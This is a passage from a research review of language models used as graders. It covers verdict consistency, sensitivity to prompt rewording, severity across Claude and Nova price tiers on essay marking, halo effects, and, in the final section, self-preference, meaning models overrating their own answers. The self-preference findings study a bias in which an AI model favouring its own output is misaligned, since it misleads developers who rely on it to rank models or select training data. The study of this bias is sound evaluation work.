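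Qwen3 repeats its verdicts more consistently on some tasks than on others. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran the 32-billion-parameter model three times on MT-Bench conversations, with ties allowed, and got the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Even when verdicts vary, taking the majority verdict may not help much. When the same model checked summaries for factual errors, using the majority of three runs raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%.

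Voting can also make a verdict more stable without making it more correct. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, about 11 votes were enough to match the majority of 50 votes by the same model with 95% probability. Matching that majority counted as success even if the majority was wrong.

Mixing different models did not restore independence either, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine is worth about two votes. Yang and colleagues also had pairs of graders debate, but did not keep the records needed to tell why the graders' verdicts changed.

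### Four releases of one MiniMax model

Buyers can also replace a grader with a newer release instead of a larger model. Yang and colleagues studied this option using MiniMax's M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7. The company's report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), states that M2 has 229.9 billion parameters and uses 9.8 billion for each token, and that the progress from M2 to M2.7 came mainly from post-training. The size series varies the number of parameters within one generation, while the release series does roughly the opposite.

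No release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points from the one before it on any of the three tests with pairs. None of the nine changes was statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. Small gains could still have added up to at most 6.6 points over three releases.

The models had improved a great deal at other tasks. MiniMax reports that scores rose between M2 and M2.7 on all eleven benchmarks it tracked across the series, including by 11 points on a test of graduate-level science and by 33.8 points on a test of finding information on the web. Much of the new training data came from tasks such as programming, searching and using software tools. Training on those tasks evidently did not make the models better at choosing the answer that people prefer.

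Yang and colleagues did not test the Qwen3 and MiniMax series against each other, so these results do not show that size improves a grader and newer training does not. The reliable gains in Qwen3 came from replacing a very weak grader, which did no better than chance on LLMBar. No MiniMax release was that weak, so the fairer comparison is with the later Qwen3 steps, from 4 to 14 and from 14 to 32 billion parameters. Those steps did not pass the corrected test either.

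## Whether a larger Qwen3 keeps its verdict when the instruction is reworded

Yang and colleagues collected repeated votes from Qwen3 with the same instruction each time. But two researchers who want the same thing judged will word their instructions differently. A grader whose verdict changes with the wording cannot consistently match human judgement text by text, because the human verdict on each text stays the same.

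Average results can hide this problem. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

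A stable grader is not necessarily accurate. GPT-4o mini gave steady but inaccurate marks, and in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the more repeatable of two small graders agreed less with people.

### Two wordings, each used twice

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how much rewording changes a grader's verdicts. They took 880 items with human labels from existing collections and set four tasks:

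- *Factuality*: decide whether a statement is correct (250 items).
- *Coherence*: rate a summary from 1 to 5 (250 items).
- *Relevance*: choose which of two passages better fits a search query (250 items).
- *Preference*: choose the better of two chatbot answers (130 items).

Each task has five instructions, and each item is paired with two of them. For example, under one factuality instruction, the model judges whether a statement is factually correct and may answer only YES or NO. Under another, it judges whether the same statement is accurate and must answer in one word, YES or NO.

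The researchers gave the grader each of the two instructions twice, at a temperature of zero, and calculated three figures:

- *Agreement across wordings* is the share of items that get the same verdict under both instructions.
- *Agreement on repeats* is the share that get the same verdict when the grader sees an identical prompt again.
- The *loss from rewording* is the first figure minus the second. If a grader agrees with itself on 90% of items across wordings and 96% on repeats, the loss is −0.06.

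None of these figures uses the human labels, so they measure stability only.

### Raw agreement and the corrected loss

The 25 graders included Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The first table gives agreement across wordings, with agreement on repeats in brackets.

| Task | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.852 (0.912) | 0.888 (0.930) | 0.952 (0.996) |
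| Coherence | 0.560 (0.728) | 0.576 (0.780) | 0.704 (0.976) |
| Relevance | 0.870 (0.908) | 0.932 (0.960) | 0.952 (0.992) |
| Preference | 0.769 (0.827) | 0.869 (0.912) | 0.954 (0.996) |

Both kinds of agreement rise with size on every task. The loss from rewording follows no such pattern.

| Task | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.060 | −0.042 | −0.044 |
| Coherence | −0.168* | −0.204* | −0.272 |
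| Relevance | −0.032 | −0.004 | −0.036 |
| Preference | −0.065* | −0.050 | −0.027 |

The asterisks mark results that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider too noisy to interpret, because agreement on repeats was below 0.90. Among the other results, the loss shrinks as model size increases on preference, barely changes above 14 billion parameters on factuality, and is smallest for the middle model on relevance. The researchers conclude that parameter count did not predict stability within this family. They add that the series is incomplete, since it has no model below 8 billion parameters and the smaller models have more unreadable results.

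The reversal on relevance may not mean much. The researchers showed each pair of passages in both orders but calculated the loss from only one. In that order, the 14-billion-parameter model's verdicts appear from the figures to have agreed across wordings on 95.6% of items, the same as the 32-billion-parameter model's. In the other order, its agreement was about 90.8%, so its loss of 0.004 may be unusually favourable.

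### How a noisier grader can show a smaller loss

A small grader that often contradicts itself on identical prompts has less agreement for rewording to destroy. Suppose that a grader chooses answer A with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under the other. For a two-way choice, the expected loss on that item is

loss = −(*p* − *q*)²

A grader that always chooses A under the first wording and always chooses B under the second has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. Its agreement is 1 on repeats and 0 across wordings, so its loss is −1. A noisy grader might choose A 70% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second. Its answers then match on 58% of repeats and 42% of reworded prompts, so its loss is only −0.16. Rewording reverses the more likely answer in both cases, but the noisy grader seems much less sensitive to wording.

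An experiment with a single model shows the same effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then through an agent harness, software that gave it the items in batches of fifty. In the harness, its agreement on repeats for coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The loss from rewording, which is the gap between the two scores, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the model was less dependable by both measures.

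The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model almost always repeats its verdict when the instruction is unchanged, so nearly every change after rewording counts towards its loss. The smaller models change their verdicts more often, but part of that change is subtracted because they also change verdicts when the instruction stays the same.

### Does size cause the noise?

Some of the smaller models' apparent changes of verdict are formatting failures. When the researchers' program could not read an answer, they counted it as a disagreement. On preference, the 8-billion model gave about 58 unreadable answers out of 520, and 60 of its 260 comparisons across wordings counted as disagreements. Each comparison uses two answers, so unreadable answers accounted for at least 29 of the 60 disagreements and perhaps nearly all of them. If only readable answers counted, the model's agreement across wordings would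 be between 0.87 and 0.99. The 32-billion model, which gave no unreadable answers, reached 0.95.

The rise in raw agreement on preference therefore doesn't show that the larger model's judgement is steadier. Relevance has the same problem, because 8.2% of the 8-billion model's answers were unreadable. On factuality and coherence, fewer than 1% of its answers were unreadable, so formatting cannot explain the rise. Out of 250 factuality items, the verdict changed on 37 with the 8-billion model and on 12 with the 32-billion model.

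Even if the noise in the smaller Qwen3 models is real, their size may not be the cause. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was more repeatable than GPT-4o or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. In JudgeSense, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave the same verdict on at least 98% of repeats in every task. The noise may therefore come from something specific to the smaller Qwen3 models or from how the hosting service ran them.

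### Other comparisons of size

Two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, offer a cleaner comparison, although the researchers did not treat them as a size series. Both use 17 billion parameters for each token, but Maverick has 128 expert sub-networks to Scout's 16, so Maverick has far more parameters in total. Both models' results were repeatable enough to interpret on all four tasks.

| Loss from rewording | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
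|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.102 | −0.080 |
| Coherence | −0.330 | −0.222 |
| Relevance | −0.070 | −0.022 |
| Preference | −0.131 | −0.058 |

The larger model lost less on every task, although the factuality difference could easily be due to chance. The irregular pattern in Qwen3 is therefore only weak evidence that size has no effect on how sensitive models in general are to wording.

Results for larger Qwen3 models are mixed. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. They added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the instructions. For each version, they estimated how much texts with the same mark differed in quality, then measured how much this estimate varied between versions. It varied less for the larger model on all four criteria for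 news summaries, but more on three of five criteria for chatbot answers and four of five for conversations. The researchers concluded that scale makes models that grade text more robust to changes in the prompt, but their Qwen3 results support this only for summaries.

For the smallest models, there is evidence from answering questions but not from grading. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave six Qwen3 models several wordings of the same questions. On school mathematics problems, the share of questions that a model got right in some wordings and wrong in others fell from 48% at 0.6 billion parameters to 17% at 14 billion and 16% at 32 billion. This share is not corrected for noise, and it improves with size much as raw agreement does in JudgeSense.

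On a set of difficult factual questions, the smallest model was more consistent across wordings than any of the five larger ones, but it answered none of the original questions correctly.

### Five-point ratings and two-way choices

Stability depended more on the type of verdict than on model size. Across the graders with readable results, the average loss from rewording was 0.181 on coherence, compared with 0.057 on factuality, 0.045 on preference and 0.034 on relevance. Coherence is the only task with a five-point scale, which leaves more room for small changes, and most of the changes were by a single point. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), rewording a prompt likewise moved about 30% of marks by one point.

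Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this explanation by merging marks of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low". The coherence loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which was still the largest of the four but only about 1.3 times the factuality loss. Splitting the marks at another point could change the result.

Two-way choices may also hide uncertainty. If rewording lowers the probability of YES from 0.95 to 0.60, a grader at a temperature of zero still answers YES, while a similar shift on a five-point scale might change the mark. Verdicts also match more often by chance when there are only two options. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five models with five wordings of each instruction. Verdicts were identical more often on two-way tasks than on tasks with longer scales (32% compared with 14%), but agreement after correction for chance was slightly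 lower (0.21 compared with 0.28).

Rewording also affected the models more than people. Subasic and colleagues gave the same reworded instructions to ten human annotators, whose chance-corrected agreement was between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the coefficient. The models averaged 0.40 on the coefficient that gave 0.80 for people.

This comparison assumes that the reworded instructions mean the same thing, which annotators in that experiment broadly confirmed. If two instructions set slightly different standards, a grader that follows both correctly will look unstable. Bellibatlu and colleagues had no independent check that the JudgeSense instructions were equivalent, but they compared the answer formats and key terms and published all twenty instructions for readers to judge.

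### Which measure a user needs

"Size does not predict stability" applies to Qwen3's corrected loss, but not to its raw agreement across wordings, which rose with size on all four tasks. A user who asks for each verdict once and acts on it needs the raw figure, because a changed verdict does the same harm whether the wording or noise caused it. For that user, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is the steadiest of the three. If the user can ask again whenever an answer is unreadable, the larger model's advantage on preference and relevance may be much smaller.

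The corrected loss helps in deciding how to make a grader more stable. Repeating the same prompt and combining the answers reduces noise but does not remove the effect of wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two graders each judged ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent instructions, and the majority verdict still differed between the instructions for 5 of the 20 pairs of grader and question.

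Averaging scores over several wordings addresses both problems but takes more calls to the model. Subasic and colleagues found that the average score from five wordings correlated with human marks at 0.54 to 0.55 on three datasets, against 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. They acknowledge that some of this gain may come simply from asking five times.

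## Severity across the price tiers of Claude and Amazon Nova

Averaging over several wordings makes a mark steadier but does not correct a grader that is too harsh under every wording. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured harshness in twelve graders from four companies, including three price tiers of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from cheapest to most expensive) and two of Amazon's Nova (Lite and Pro). Sunkavalli reports results for each grader, so the tiers can be compared, although that was not the study's aim.

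These tiers are based on price, not published parameter counts. Within a family, the more expensive model is probably larger. Across families, price is only loosely related to size, since the cheapest tier in the audit includes both Haiku and Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters.

### The essays and the procedure

The main test used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. Each essay gets 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, on each of five competencies, for a total of up to 1,000. Each has one set of human marks, given by unknown markers on websites where students submit essays for correction.

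The second test used 1,400 English essays from four tasks in the original ASAP collection. Two trained raters had marked each essay, so Sunkavalli could compare the graders' differences with those between human raters. The graders gave each English essay a single holistic mark, rather than the five separate marks they gave each Portuguese essay.

Every grader marked every essay at least three times, using the same rubric prompt in each language and a temperature of 0.7. A limit of 100 tokens per answer left no room for reasoning before the mark. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

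### Many-facet Rasch measurement

In an ordinary examination, each marker sees only some of the essays, so a marker with a low average may be harsh or may have received weak essays. Many-facet Rasch measurement separates the two explanations by estimating essay quality and marker severity together, on one scale. The facets are the things that can affect a mark, such as the essay, the marker and the competency.

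The model describes a choice between two neighbouring marks, such as 120 and 160 points on one ENEM competency. In its basic form, it is

log(chance of the higher mark / chance of the lower mark) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

*Quality* describes the essay, *severity* the marker and *difficulty* the competency. The *threshold* reflects how hard it is to reach that step on the scale. Sunkavalli added a term for the round, in case marks shifted between the three rounds.

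Suppose an essay has a quality of 1.0, the competency a difficulty of 0.2 and the step a threshold of 0.3 (the numbers are invented). With a marker of severity 0, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the chance of the higher mark rather than the lower one is 62%. With a marker of severity 1, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the chance is 38%. The units are logits, and each extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher mark by about 2.7.

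Sunkavalli set the severity of the human marks to zero. On this scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest grader at 2.34, which means the odds of it giving the higher mark were about a tenth of those under the human standard.

Every grader marked every Portuguese essay, so simple averages also show how severe the graders were, and they give the same order as the Rasch model. This check is useful because the model fitted the data imperfectly. It treats the five marks for one essay as separate pieces of evidence, but the graders' five marks were more alike than the model predicted.

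### Similar rankings, very different marks

On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 was the most lenient grader, at 30 points above the human average, while Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points below it. On average, Sonnet 4.6 would therefore give the same essay about 219 points less than Llama 3.3, a difference of more than one 40-point step on every competency.

Correlations with the human marks hardly reflect this difference. They were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve graders, so someone who chose by correlation could have picked the harshest grader or the most lenient. QWK ranged more widely, from 0.18 to 0.38, because it also falls when average marks differ.

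On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and mildest model graders was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the task, while the two trained human raters differed by 1% or less. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the extremes of eleven graders will usually be further apart than two people are. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the model graders' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

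Such differences matter most when a mark decides whether someone passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the Portuguese essays would have passed on the human marks but failed on Nova Lite's. Adjusting Nova Lite's marks to match 100 human-marked essays cut this share to 10%.

### Three tiers of Claude and two of Nova

The table compares tiers within each family. An offset is the grader's average mark minus the human average. "Typical error" is the square root of the average squared difference from the human marks. The next column, calculated from the published figures, shows how much of that error would remain if all the grader's marks were shifted equally to match the human average.

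| Grader | Portuguese offset | Correlation | Typical error | Error without the offset | English offset, % of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 | 159 | −31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 | −21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 204 | 160 | −17.2 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 | −21.9 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 167 | 155 | −16.7 |

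On the English essays, severity falls with each step up in price. On the Portuguese essays, it falls from Haiku to Sonnet and then rises, so that Opus is nearly as harsh as Haiku. The 99% intervals for Haiku and Opus overlap, while Sonnet's is well below both. On these essays, the more expensive Opus had a slightly higher correlation than Sonnet but gave marks 71 points lower.

The English pattern is less consistent across individual tasks. Opus was milder than Haiku on all four tasks, but Sonnet was the harshest of the three on one. The order also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric, the rank correlation between the old and new orders of severity was 0.56, which implies that about 12 of the 55 pairs of graders swapped places. In Portuguese the correlation was 0.89, which implies that about three pairs did.

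The higher price tier has a more consistent benefit in Nova than in Claude. Nova Pro was milder than Nova Lite on the Portuguese essays and on all four English tasks, and its Portuguese marks correlated slightly better with the human ones.

With the offset removed, the three Claude tiers have almost the same error, about 160 points. This is modestly better than giving every essay the average human mark, which would produce a typical error of about 180 points because that is the standard deviation of the human marks. Before the correction, Haiku, Opus and Nova Lite all did worse than this baseline. The human marks are also unreliable to an unknown degree, which makes every grader look less accurate than it is.

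The tiers also differed little in how well they repeated their own marks. Each Claude model reached the usual standard of consistency (0.80 on a scale to 1) with one marking, while Nova Lite and Nova Pro both needed the average of two.

### Why might the order change between the two collections?

The language differs, but so do the writers, the kind of essay and the form of the mark. To isolate the effect of the mark's form, Sunkavalli had eleven of the graders give some of the Portuguese essays a single mark from 0 to 1,000 instead of five marks. This change alone shifted the graders' severity by −0.79 to +0.41 of the human standard deviation, or roughly −140 to +75 points. A shift of that size could easily reverse the order of two Claude tiers.

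Severity can change even more with the type of work. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Opus 4.6 mark handwritten computer-graphics exams with a detailed marking scheme. On 20 papers, its total marks had a correlation of 0.97 with the instructor's and were 0.68 of a mark too high out of 20. The same model scored Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays 147 points too low out of 1,000. The exam included multiple-choice and short written questions, which leave markers less room to apply different standards. AlGhamdi was both the instructor and the only human marker.

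Haiku 4.5 was the harshest of Sunkavalli's graders on English essays. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, where it marked projects written by language models, it was among the three most generous of the seven graders, with an average mark of 76%. A school therefore can't rely on a published figure to correct for Haiku's severity and has to measure the offset on its own essays, with its own prompt.

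### A new version can matter more than a higher tier

Sunkavalli compared five older models with their successors on the Portuguese essays. A positive shift means that the newer model gives higher marks.

| Change of model | Shift in average mark | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
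| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

The largest difference between neighbouring tiers in the previous table is 85 points, from Nova Lite to Nova Pro. Two of the five version changes were larger. The update from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 also reversed the order of the tiers. Sonnet was 71 points milder than Opus at version 4.5 and 42 points harsher at 4.6. On the English essays, the two 4.6 models were nearly equal in severity, at −18.4% and −17.8% of the scale.

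To check whether chance could explain the shifts, Sunkavalli took the difference between the old and new marks for each essay and flipped its sign at random, many times. If the two versions were equally severe, a flipped set should look much like the real one. All five shifts were larger than nearly every result from the flipped sets, even after correcting for the five comparisons.

None of the newer models had a lower correlation with the human marks. Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays at least as well as Sonnet 4.5, but its QWK was about a third lower because its marks were so low. If a school replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 partway through a year, the 133-point drop would look as if its students' writing had worsened by 0.74 of a standard deviation.

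QWK clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's expectation that new versions would shift severity but leave QWK about the same, so that users would not notice. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, and changes in how it ran them may explain some of the shifts. Access can also end without much warning. Sonnet 4 has no English results because its provider closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's between the Portuguese and English rounds.

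### Are weak essays marked up and strong ones down?

A single offset describes a grader's severity accurately only if the grader is equally harsh on all essays. Sunkavalli sorted the Portuguese essays by their human marks and found that the graders scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, which looks like strong spread compression.

However, part of this pattern is regression to the mean and would appear with any second marker, as in the comparison by Mathew and colleagues.

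The English essays allow a better test because each has two independent human marks. Sunkavalli sorted them by the first rater's mark and compared the graders with the second rater, whose errors had not affected the sorting. As a control, Sunkavalli compared the two human raters in the same way.

Compression remained on two of the four tasks. On those two, all eleven graders became harsher relative to the second rater as quality rose, while the human control showed the opposite slope. The third task showed no compression, and on the fourth, which asked for long narratives, the graders tended to become more lenient as quality rose. The 62 and 216 points are therefore upper limits on the true effect for the Portuguese essays, and adding a constant to all marks would be unfair to some students on some tasks.

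It is harder to tell whether higher tiers compress less. The formula given earlier for the average squared difference allows a rough estimate of each model's spread from its offset, correlation and typical error. The estimates are about 135 points for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 and about 155 for Opus 4.5, compared with 180 for the human markers. The equation also has a much smaller solution for each model, but those values don't fit the total variation in the audit. So Opus probably used the scale a little more as the human markers did, although it was almost as harsh as Haiku. The estimates for Nova Lite and Nova Pro are only about 90 and 100 points, with too much rounding error to rank them.

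### Halo: one impression behind five marks

A marker shows a *halo effect* when one general impression influences all the separate marks for an essay. For example, a lively opening might raise the mark for grammar. According to Eckes and Jin (2022), common ways to detect halo in human raters are to look for high correlations between marks on different criteria or unusually little variation among one person's marks.

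Students who organise an essay well often have good grammar too, so high correlations alone don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch model to predict each mark from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The *residual* is the actual mark minus the prediction. If a grader's residuals for the same essay tend to be high together or low together, something other than these three factors is raising or lowering the marks together.

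In the planned comparison, the model graders appeared to show more halo than people. Their residuals correlated at 0.264 on average on the Portuguese essays, compared with 0.148 for trained raters on two English tasks. The difference just passed the 0.10 threshold set in advance, but the models and people had marked different essays on different criteria.

Sunkavalli then had the graders mark the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters and analysed everyone together. The direction reversed:

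| English task | Median grader | Range of graders | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No grader showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. Sunkavalli treats the second comparison as the better estimate but considers the question open, because the method is so sensitive to who is in the analysis. The human raters' values ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed with the graders.

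Halo did not decrease as model price rose. On the Portuguese essays, it was 0.19 for Haiku 4.5, 0.15 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.22 for Opus 4.5, and 0.25 for Nova Lite and 0.38 for Nova Pro. Asking for each competency in a separate call reduced halo more than using a more expensive model did. Among six cheap graders, it lowered the median from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Severity in other Rasch studies

A smaller comparison, *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), also includes a pair of models from one generation. Ten models and two certified raters marked 120 pieces of writing by 30 American college students learning Chinese. One of the raters had first given the models worked examples and guidance.

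Gemini 1.5 Pro was more lenient in holistic marking, with a severity of −0.14 logits, compared with 0.23 for the model listed only as Gemini 1.5, presumably the cheaper Flash. The human raters were at −0.20 and −0.81, so Pro was closer to both. It also had the higher QWK in six of eight comparisons (four tasks with two raters each). But Pro's marks fitted the Rasch model less well than the other Gemini 1.5 model's did, which suggests that it graded less consistently.

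Newer models were often harsher. Among OpenAI's models, severity rose from −0.37 for ChatGPT 3.5 to 0.02 for ChatGPT 4, 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for o1, a model built for reasoning. Gemini 2.0 was the harshest, at 1.25. With only 30 students, these figures are a weak basis for ranking models, and the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), warns against doing so.

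In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) looked for a link between severity and general ability. They had 33 models rate 70 social media comments for signs of hate speech and placed the models on a scale derived from human ratings. "Severe" here means slow to call a comment hateful. The nine models they studied most closely were all quicker to call a comment hateful than the median human rater.

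In the full group, models that scored higher on a general test of ability graded more severely (correlation 0.52), which generally brought them closer to the human standard. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that changes in post-training, reasoning or better judgement could explain this. Models from the same company could still differ widely, and the group varied in generation as well as size.

Correcting for severity does not make models' largest errors fall on the same texts as people's. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted Rasch models to the ratings that 17 open models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters gave 1,600 news summaries. Across summaries and criteria, the sizes of the models' and people's remaining errors had a rank correlation of 0.09. With only the seven models of at least 7 billion parameters, it was 0.04, although the correlation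 for overall summary quality rose slightly, from 0.37 to 0.41.

### Newer commercial tiers

There is little evidence on more recent models, and much of it compares models that differ in both tier and generation. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a QWK of 0.832 with human marks, while the older but higher-tier Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.808. Cheaper models can therefore match older ones from a higher tier, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size within a generation.

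*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) offers cleaner comparisons between model sizes. GPT-4.1 agreed better with human ratings than GPT-4.1 mini on all four sets of scores (0.777 against 0.666 on the first). GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-5 mini on all four when both reasoned briefly, but GPT-5 mini was slightly ahead on three when both reasoned at length. The choice between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini may therefore depend on how much reasoning the user pays for.

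*Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) also covers three GPT-5 tiers, but the models seem to have summarised the essays for an automated scoring system instead of marking them. The QWKs were 0.835 with the full model, 0.844 with mini and 0.833 with nano, but these figures don't show that the three would grade equally well.

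As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare grading between tiers of the Claude 5 series or of Gemini 4. For GPT-6, the closest comparison is the test of Sol and Luna on student projects, in which Luna graded less harshly than Sol and its marks correlated better with the teaching assistants'. Luna is presumably the smaller model, since the researchers otherwise used it alongside Flash and Haiku models. The test covered only 56 projects, so the difference in correlation could be due to chance.

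*sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, compared leading models from three companies by having each choose the better of two attempts at a software task. Gemini 4 Argon matched an engineer's choice on 14 of 15 pairs, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on 9. Even if Argon was right on every pair that Astra got right, two equally good graders would differ by as much as Argon and Astra did about 6% of the time by chance.

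On individual criteria, all three models agreed with the engineer on 85% or 86% of verdicts, about as often as a second engineer did. But when the models were unanimous, both engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own, which probably raised all these figures.

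## Whether larger models favour their own writing

Self-preference is a model's tendency to overrate its own text. Unlike severity, which affects every text a grader marks, it matters only when a model grades its own work. Developers often use models this way, to rank a group of chatbots that includes the grader or to choose which of a model's own answers it should learn from. If self-preference grew with size, the largest model in a family could be a poor choice for these jobs even if it agreed best with people on text it didn't write.

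### Separating bias from quality

Larger models usually write better answers, so the raw share of verdicts in a model's own favour can rise with size without any bias.

Researchers therefore need a separate measure of quality. They can use human judgements, the verdicts of unrelated models or, in subjects such as mathematics, a known correct answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used unrelated models as the reference and defined the bias score as

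bias = share of pairs where the grader prefers its own answer − share where the reference prefers that answer

Suppose a grader picks its own answer over a rival's on 68 of 100 questions, and the reference picks the grader's answer on 60. The bias is then 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08, or 8 points. A negative bias means the grader underrates its own answers.

The formula can mislead when the grader is poor. For example, a weak model's answers might deserve to win 10 comparisons out of 100, and the model might be unable to tell good answers from bad. If it guesses, it will pick its own answer about 50 times and get a bias score of 40 points without favouring itself. A model whose answers deserve to win 80 times would score −30 if it guessed in the same way. Random errors therefore make weak models appear to favour their own answers and strong models appear to favour those of other models.

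### Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on open-ended tasks

*Beyond the Surface* covers three tasks, with 500 items each: general chatbot requests from AlpacaEval, questions that invite common misconceptions, and translation from German to English. The grader received each pair of answers in both orders. The reference was the combined verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 AlpacaEval pairs, this reference agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

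The researchers had the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, before post-training, each judge its own AlpacaEval answers against the other's. The smaller model had a bias score of 21.6 points and the larger one 0.4.

The researchers also compared Qwen2.5 models of several sizes with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The bias score was 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 at 14 billion. The published win rates imply scores of 2.6 at 32 billion and −2.2 at 72 billion. They concluded that larger models show less self-preference and recommended them as graders.

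But guessing could produce the 41.7 points if the smallest model's answers should have won about 8% of the time, which is plausible against a model 140 times its size.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation with the same answers and reference verdicts. They took the pairs in which the grader's own answer was worse, replaced that answer with another model's answer that had lost to the same rival, and asked the grader again. If a grader supports a losing answer just as often when another model wrote it, authorship does not explain the mistake. The table shows the average probability that each Qwen2.5 model gave to its own losing answer, and how far this exceeded the probability it gave to the substitute.

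| Qwen2.5 parameters | Probability given to own losing answer | Excess over the substitute, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model was close to guessing. Larger models supported their own losing answers less often, but whether they had written an answer affected their verdicts more. The same answers can therefore support the claim that self-preference falls with size or that it rises, depending on the measure.

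The substitutes are not a perfect control, because two losing answers need not be equally bad. A strong model's failed answer may be better than a weak model's, and a good grader would detect the difference. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by restricting the substitutes to models of similar ability, and their findings held. But few models are as able as the strongest graders, so the excess may still be somewhat too high for those graders.

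### Questions with a known answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+), which can be marked without a reference panel. Each of eleven graders compared its own answers with those of the same seven models. The table shows how often a grader preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other was right.

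| Grader | Mathematics | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3 billion | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7 billion | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14 billion | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32 billion | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
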